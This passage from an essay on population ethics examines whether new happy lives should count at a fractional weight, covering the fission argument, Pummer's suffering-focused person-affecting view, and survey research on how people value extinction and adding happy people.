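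But a graded view faces its own dilemma, because the lever problem returns when creating someone makes others worse off. Suppose creating Bobby makes an existing person worse off by 50. When the levers are tied, a wide view counts the difference between Amy and Bobby in full, and the gain of 99 outweighs the loss. When the levers are separate and we have already created Amy, Bobby is an extra person whose life counts for only 10, so we should pull the right lever. A narrow discount avoids this inconsistency, since creating Bobby never counts for more than 10, but it also shrinks the benefits of better policies for future generations.

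### What if one person becomes two?

Thornley's fission argument concerns the distinction between existing and new people. Suppose surgeons can divide Anna's brain and put each half into a replica of her body. The resulting people, Lefty and Righty, would both share her psychology and continue her stream of consciousness.

If Anna doesn't split, her life is worth 80. If she does, she has 10 units before the operation, and then Lefty and Righty have 60 each. Thornley argues that splitting is better for her, using an intermediate case in which Lefty has 90 and Righty has 10. If only Lefty survived, Anna would in effect get 100 units (her 10 plus Lefty's 90), which is better than 80. Righty's survival doesn't seem to make this worse for her, since she wouldn't gain by having the surgeon discard the right half of her brain. Moving from 90 and 10 to 60 and 60 increases the total and distributes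 it more equally, so it seems better again.

But if Lefty and Righty count as new people with a w of 0.1, the split is worth only 22. Even a w of 0.5 gives 70, which is less than 80. Melchin would then have to reject a split that is better for Anna and good for the two people who result.

The alternative is to count Lefty and Righty in full, as continuations of Anna. Thornley thinks this brings back the total view's problems in a new form. We might have to split everyone into vast numbers of people with lives barely worth living, or create another happy copy of one person instead of relieving someone else's suffering. He concludes that person-affecting views lose most of their advantages.

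This argument weakens the motivation for person-affecting views but doesn't refute them, and it relies on the judgment that the fission cases are about as implausible as the originals. For one of them, a huge sacrifice now for a tiny chance of a vast future, Thornley says he has run out of arguments and can only report his own view. Melchin can also answer the case of the happy copy, because she gives extra weight to misery and so can put relieving it first even if the copy's happiness counts in full. The fission argument threatens her discount for new people much more than her concern about suffering.

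### A person-affecting view that takes future suffering seriously

Pummer defends a view that would give Melchin much of what she wants. Like Thomas, he borrows Gert's distinction between reasons that can require an act and reasons that can only justify it. On his view, any suffering in a new life is a requiring reason not to create that life. Happiness is never a requiring reason to create anyone, but it can justify creating someone despite the suffering their life will contain.

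Suppose Amy would have 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering, and Bobby would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering. If Amy is the only person we can create, her happiness justifies creating her. If we can create Bobby instead, creating Amy is wrong, because her life contains no extra happiness to justify the extra suffering. Creating nobody is still permissible.

Cases in which the lives differ only in happiness are harder to deal with. If Amy would have 40 happy years and Bobby 60, with no suffering in either life, Pummer accepts that we may create either. He doubts the intuition that we must choose Bobby, because we can barely imagine a life without even a moment of boredom. If both lives also contain six months of suffering, he thinks Bobby's 20 extra happy years partly "silence" (weaken) the reason against creating him, so we must choose Bobby over Amy.

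The view's implications for the two policies depend on how much suffering the lives contain. If the people at 6 are worse off at least partly because they suffer more, there is moral pressure to choose the people at 8, and Pummer expects similar verdicts in a wide range of realistic cases. But he allows for exceptions, such as vaccines that would lead to future people who live to 60 in place of different people who die at 40. If the extra years would bring considerable suffering and not enough happiness, we may decline to invest in the vaccines, and might even be required to decline. Pummer also sees no moral pressure to settle space merely to increase total happiness, which is close to Melchin's attitude. The lever case is still a problem for the view, though. We may create the Amy who will suffer for six months and then decline to create Bobby, but we may not do the same thing when the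 levers are tied together.

Pummer adds that happiness counts in favour of creating someone, even though there is nothing unkind or irrational about ignoring it. Melchin may mean this when she says she values creating happy people "somewhat", but it isn't the same as a small w. On Pummer's view, no number of happy lives could add up to a requirement to create them, whereas with a w of 0.1, a large enough number outweighs almost anything. Melchin also says that creating happy people is "much less valuable" than preventing misery, which sounds more like a difference of degree, as with a small w.

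### What could justify a fraction?

The usual arguments support a w of either 0 or 1. If an outcome can be better only by being better for someone, and existing can't be better for a person than not existing, then w is 0. If happy lives are good because of the love, friendship and knowledge in them, as *It's Good To Create Happy People* argues, then w should be 1, since these things are just as good in a new life as in an existing one.

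Partiality comes in degrees, so it might support an intermediate position. Gloor compares people with person-affecting goals to a utilitarian parent, who cares primarily about humanity at large but doesn't neglect their own children. They can divide their concern between the two groups without a theory that determines how much each gets, which suits an anti-realist like Melchin. But while this explains why she might do less for contingent people, it doesn't explain why their lives would add less value to the world.

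Uncertainty could also produce a fractional w. Someone who is 20% confident in the total view and otherwise neutral might act roughly as if w were 0.2, and their w would change as they came across new arguments, including the ones above. But Melchin presents her discount as part of what she values, not as a hedge.

Neither approach gives her a value for w, and the value can affect what she should do. On the low estimate of the future discussed earlier, money does more good spent on bednets than on finding asteroids if w is 0.05, but finding asteroids does more good if w is 0.1. To choose between bednets and finding asteroids, she would need a reason to prefer one weight to the other.

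## Do most people value adding happy people to the world?

Melchin would give a larger future population much higher priority if most people, on reflection, really cared about having one. Psychologists have asked the public related questions since 2019. On average, Americans in these studies think adding one happy person improves the world, but they slightly prefer a billion happy people to ten billion when they have to choose.

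### Children and deaths

A commenter on *Why I am probably not a longtermist* thought that most people value creating happy people, citing a survey and noting that most adults have children or say they want them. The commenter allowed that this evidence might not show what people would value on reflection, but thought it could be a decent proxy.

Wanting children is weak evidence that people value adding happy people to the world. People who want a child usually want to raise one themselves, whereas someone who valued happy lives for their own sake would be about as pleased if a stranger had the child. Melchin went into labour while replying to comments on her post, yet her w is below 1. Surveys can have the same problem. A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics*, an EA Forum post about research in this area, found it "incredibly hard" to get people to consider only the value for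 the new person, rather than for the parents or society.

Another commenter in Melchin's thread replied that most people think extinction is bad mainly because of the deaths, rather than because of the future lives it would prevent. If so, avoiding extinction wouldn't get astronomical weight. The commenter relied on *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a 2019 study by Schubert, Caviola and Faber.

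### How bad do people think extinction is?

Schubert and colleagues adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. These participants then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying. People who choose the second difference find extinction "uniquely bad", since humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members but not from losing them all.

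The main samples were 1,251 people in the UK, 855 in the US and 196 Oxford students. Each participant saw one version of the scenario.

| Version | UK | US | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| Default, with a prompt to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
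| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The percentages are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking. They partly support the commenter who stressed the deaths, because more people found extinction uniquely bad when no humans died, though in the US the increase for sterilisation narrowly missed statistical significance. Even in the sterilisation scenario, most people thought the first 80% mattered more than the last 20%. Some may have been thinking of the harm to those who could no longer have children.

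The commenter who had mentioned children pointed out that people's answers changed when they reflected. The reply was that the prompt alone persuaded only about half of the British participants and fewer than 40% of the Americans. Clear majorities appeared only when Schubert and colleagues stipulated a utopia, which we may have reason to doubt, and they didn't ask about futures worse than the present. The first commenter then claimed only that extinction would be very bad on a significant fraction of non-utilitarian views, especially under somewhat optimistic assumptions.

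Melchin can't infer much about the public's w from these figures. Suppose E people are alive and N more are expected in the future, all of them happy. The loss from the first 80% of deaths is 0.8E. The loss from the remaining deaths is 0.2E, plus wN for the lost future. The second loss is larger, making extinction uniquely bad, if wN exceeds 0.6E. If N is 10¹⁴, a w of 0.00005 is enough, so someone who discounts new lives heavily can give the same answer as a total utilitarian. People may also mind losing things other than happy lives. In the utopia version, participants read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture.

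Schubert and colleagues asked about new lives more directly in a smaller US survey. The 183 participants rated whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely). The average rating was 4.45, just above the midpoint. By contrast, 78% said that human extinction would be bad.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) report newer evidence on extinction, collected between 2022 and 2024, in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. About 69% of their first US sample and 70% of a Chinese sample thought extinction within about a century would be bad. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those dying. The duty to future generations might include bringing them into existence, or it might only require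 treating them well if they exist.

When 251 Americans ranked eight issues for society to prioritise, reducing extinction risk came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. This is fairly close to Melchin's priorities. But people's answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. In another sample, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be "the very highest priority" when they considered it by itself.

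Coleman and colleagues also gave people 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying the probability of a disaster by its severity. This had no effect on how highly participants prioritised extinction risk compared with current problems. These priorities may be fairly fixed, or participants may not have seen how to apply the lesson. Melchin would most need to know how far a preference for helping people who already exist explains the results, but Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine this rigorously.

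### One more happy person, or nine billion more

In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) ran nine experiments with American participants. In one, 157 people imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad. They rated how adding one person would change the world's value, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning no change. Adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 on average and adding an extremely unhappy person scored 3.08, so participants judged the improvement to be about as large as the deterioration.

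A second experiment, with 369 people, found the same symmetry, but the starting population affected the scores. Adding a happy person to an empty world scored 5.64, while adding one to a world of 10 billion neutral people scored 4.74.

These ratings are decent evidence that most people aren't neutral about creating happy lives. An earlier survey by the economist Spears, which Caviola and colleagues describe, also suggests this. Nearly 75% of its participants thought a couple deciding whether to have another child should consider both the happiness and the suffering the child would experience. Only 15% thought the suffering was relevant but the happiness wasn't.

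But we can't infer from the ratings whether the typical w is 0.1 or 1. Melchin values new happy lives "somewhat", so she could also give a rating above 4. To estimate w, we would need participants to compare creating a happy person with giving the same amount of happiness to someone who already exists.

Her condition was also about a larger population, not one extra person. Caviola and colleagues asked 402 people to choose between two happy civilisations that would last for millions of years, one ten times the size of the other. The scenarios ruled out overpopulation and resource shortages and included several Earth-like planets. On a scale where 7 is a strong preference for the larger civilisation and 4 is no preference, the average score was 5.12 for 10,000 inhabitants over 1,000, 4.33 for 10 million over 1 million, and 3.71 for 10 billion over 1 billion. Participants' median ideal size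 for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million.

This is the most direct evidence on whether people want humanity to be big, and it goes against the idea that they do. It isn't conclusive, because several participants still worried about crowding and the instructions left open whether other human civilisations existed.

People's concern for average happiness can also make them less keen on extra happy lives than Melchin is. In another experiment, participants compared 1,000 people at +100 with the same 1,000 people plus 1,000 others at +10. They tended to prefer the smaller population, even though they had accepted that lives at +10 are worth living. Anyone who adds up welfare with a w above 0 should prefer the larger one. But participants also tended to think that 1,000 people at −100 were worse than the same people plus 1,000 more at −90, presumably because the added people raise the average.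 When Caviola and colleagues asked in general terms whether adding unhappy people in such cases is good, participants said it was bad. These last two answers conflict, so it would be a mistake to treat all of the participants' answers as settled values.

### MacAskill and Vinding on symmetry

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill cites the ratings for one added person and reports that participants were as positive about creating a happy person as they were negative about creating an unhappy one. Magnus Vinding, who defends suffering-focused ethics, agrees that this is accurate for that question but argues that the study as a whole shows significant asymmetries.

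One of his examples comes from an experiment in which 474 people said how much happiness it takes for a population, or a single life, to be good overall. Participants said about 75% of the people in a population had to be happy. However, the happy people felt as if they were falling in love and the unhappy people as if they were being tortured, so participants may simply have thought the torture was more intense than the happiness.

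When Caviola and colleagues specified that the happiness and unhappiness were mild and equally intense, the average required share of happy people fell to 62%, or about 1.6 happy people for each unhappy one. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered either 50% or 51%. Many participants therefore weighed happiness and misery equally, and others raised the average with higher answers.

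Vinding's other main example is that as populations grew, people's preference for more happy people faded and then reversed, while their preference for fewer unhappy people became stronger. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* argues from this pattern that the public's views favour preventing futures with many miserable beings, a priority Melchin is already open to.

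Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may judge a change to a population differently from the population as a whole. Someone can think that adding a happy person is as good as adding an unhappy one is bad, yet call a world good only if a large majority of its people are happy.

The economist and ethicist Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, suspects that the wording of the question could explain the apparent contradiction. Someone might call a world good if at least 60% of its people are happy, bad if at most 40% are, and neither good nor bad in between. This person treats happiness and misery alike, but would answer "60%" when asked what share of people must be happy for a world to be good. To find out whether people treat the two alike, we would also have to ask what share makes a world bad.

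People's answers depend on how the question is worded. Vinding cites a pilot study in which 172 people considered pushing a button to create a world with 10 people who generally suffer. The median participant would push it only if the world also had at least 1,000 happy people. One of the study's authors replied with another pilot, in which creating a happy person scored only 4.4 out of 7 and creating an unhappy one scored 1.4. The author attributed this largely to the imagined machine or button, and warned against drawing strong conclusions from a single study. People may also judge acts differently from outcomes. For example, they may think that creating a happy person is good but optional.

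So MacAskill is right about adding one person, but Vinding has good reason to doubt that the symmetry extends to adding billions. The larger case matters more for an argument that depends on a vast future.

### Whose values, and after how much reflection?

Melchin cares about the values people hold after reflection, but these surveys mostly record quick judgments on questions that few participants can have considered before. Some results suggest that reflection makes people value future lives more. In the 2019 study, people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. In the 2022 experiment with the extra people at lower levels of happiness, some participants were told to think "long and hard" and others to follow their gut. Reflection raised the average score for happy populations from 3.33 to 3.91, closer to the total view but still not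 above the midpoint.

However, people can't properly consider the main arguments in a few minutes. Bruers suspects that they might favour the Asymmetry more strongly after reflecting on cases where it helps them avoid a repugnant conclusion, such as preferring an enormous population with lives barely worth living to a smaller, very happy one. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025) questions the whole approach, arguing that a utilitarian framework leaves out crucial parts of human flourishing.

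Melchin would also want to hear from a wide variety of groups. The 2026 paper's sample of 143 Chinese people helps a little, but they answered questions about extinction, not about adding happy people. David Reinstein, who summarised the evaluations for The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research, looked for follow-ups to the 2022 study, found none, and called for further surveys around the world. The 2022 results are therefore still the main evidence on adding people, though they are several years old and come only from Americans.

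Averages can hide the disagreements that interest Melchin. In 2019, Schubert and colleagues also surveyed people who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause. Of the 28 who gave the expected ranking in the default version, 24 found extinction uniquely bad, a far higher share than in any of the public samples. The Unjournal's second evaluator objected to summarising such varied moral views as what "people believe", since the average may not be anyone's view.

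None of these studies looks separately at the people who suffer most, whose values Melchin would give extra weight. Caviola and colleagues found no correlation between how happy participants were and how much happiness they required to outweigh suffering. Participants who were less willing to relive the worst day of their life in order to relive the best tended to require more happiness, but the correlation was tiny (−0.11). The sample, Americans recruited online, also probably included few of the world's worst-off people.

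For *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026), YouGov asked 2,068 UK adults how egalitarian we should be in weighing people's wellbeing. Their answers could help decide how much the welfare of the worst off should count, but not what the worst off want for the long-term future. The second evaluator's proposal comes closer to what Melchin needs. It would repeat the experiment on adding one person, this time in many countries, to see whether people's answers vary with their living conditions.
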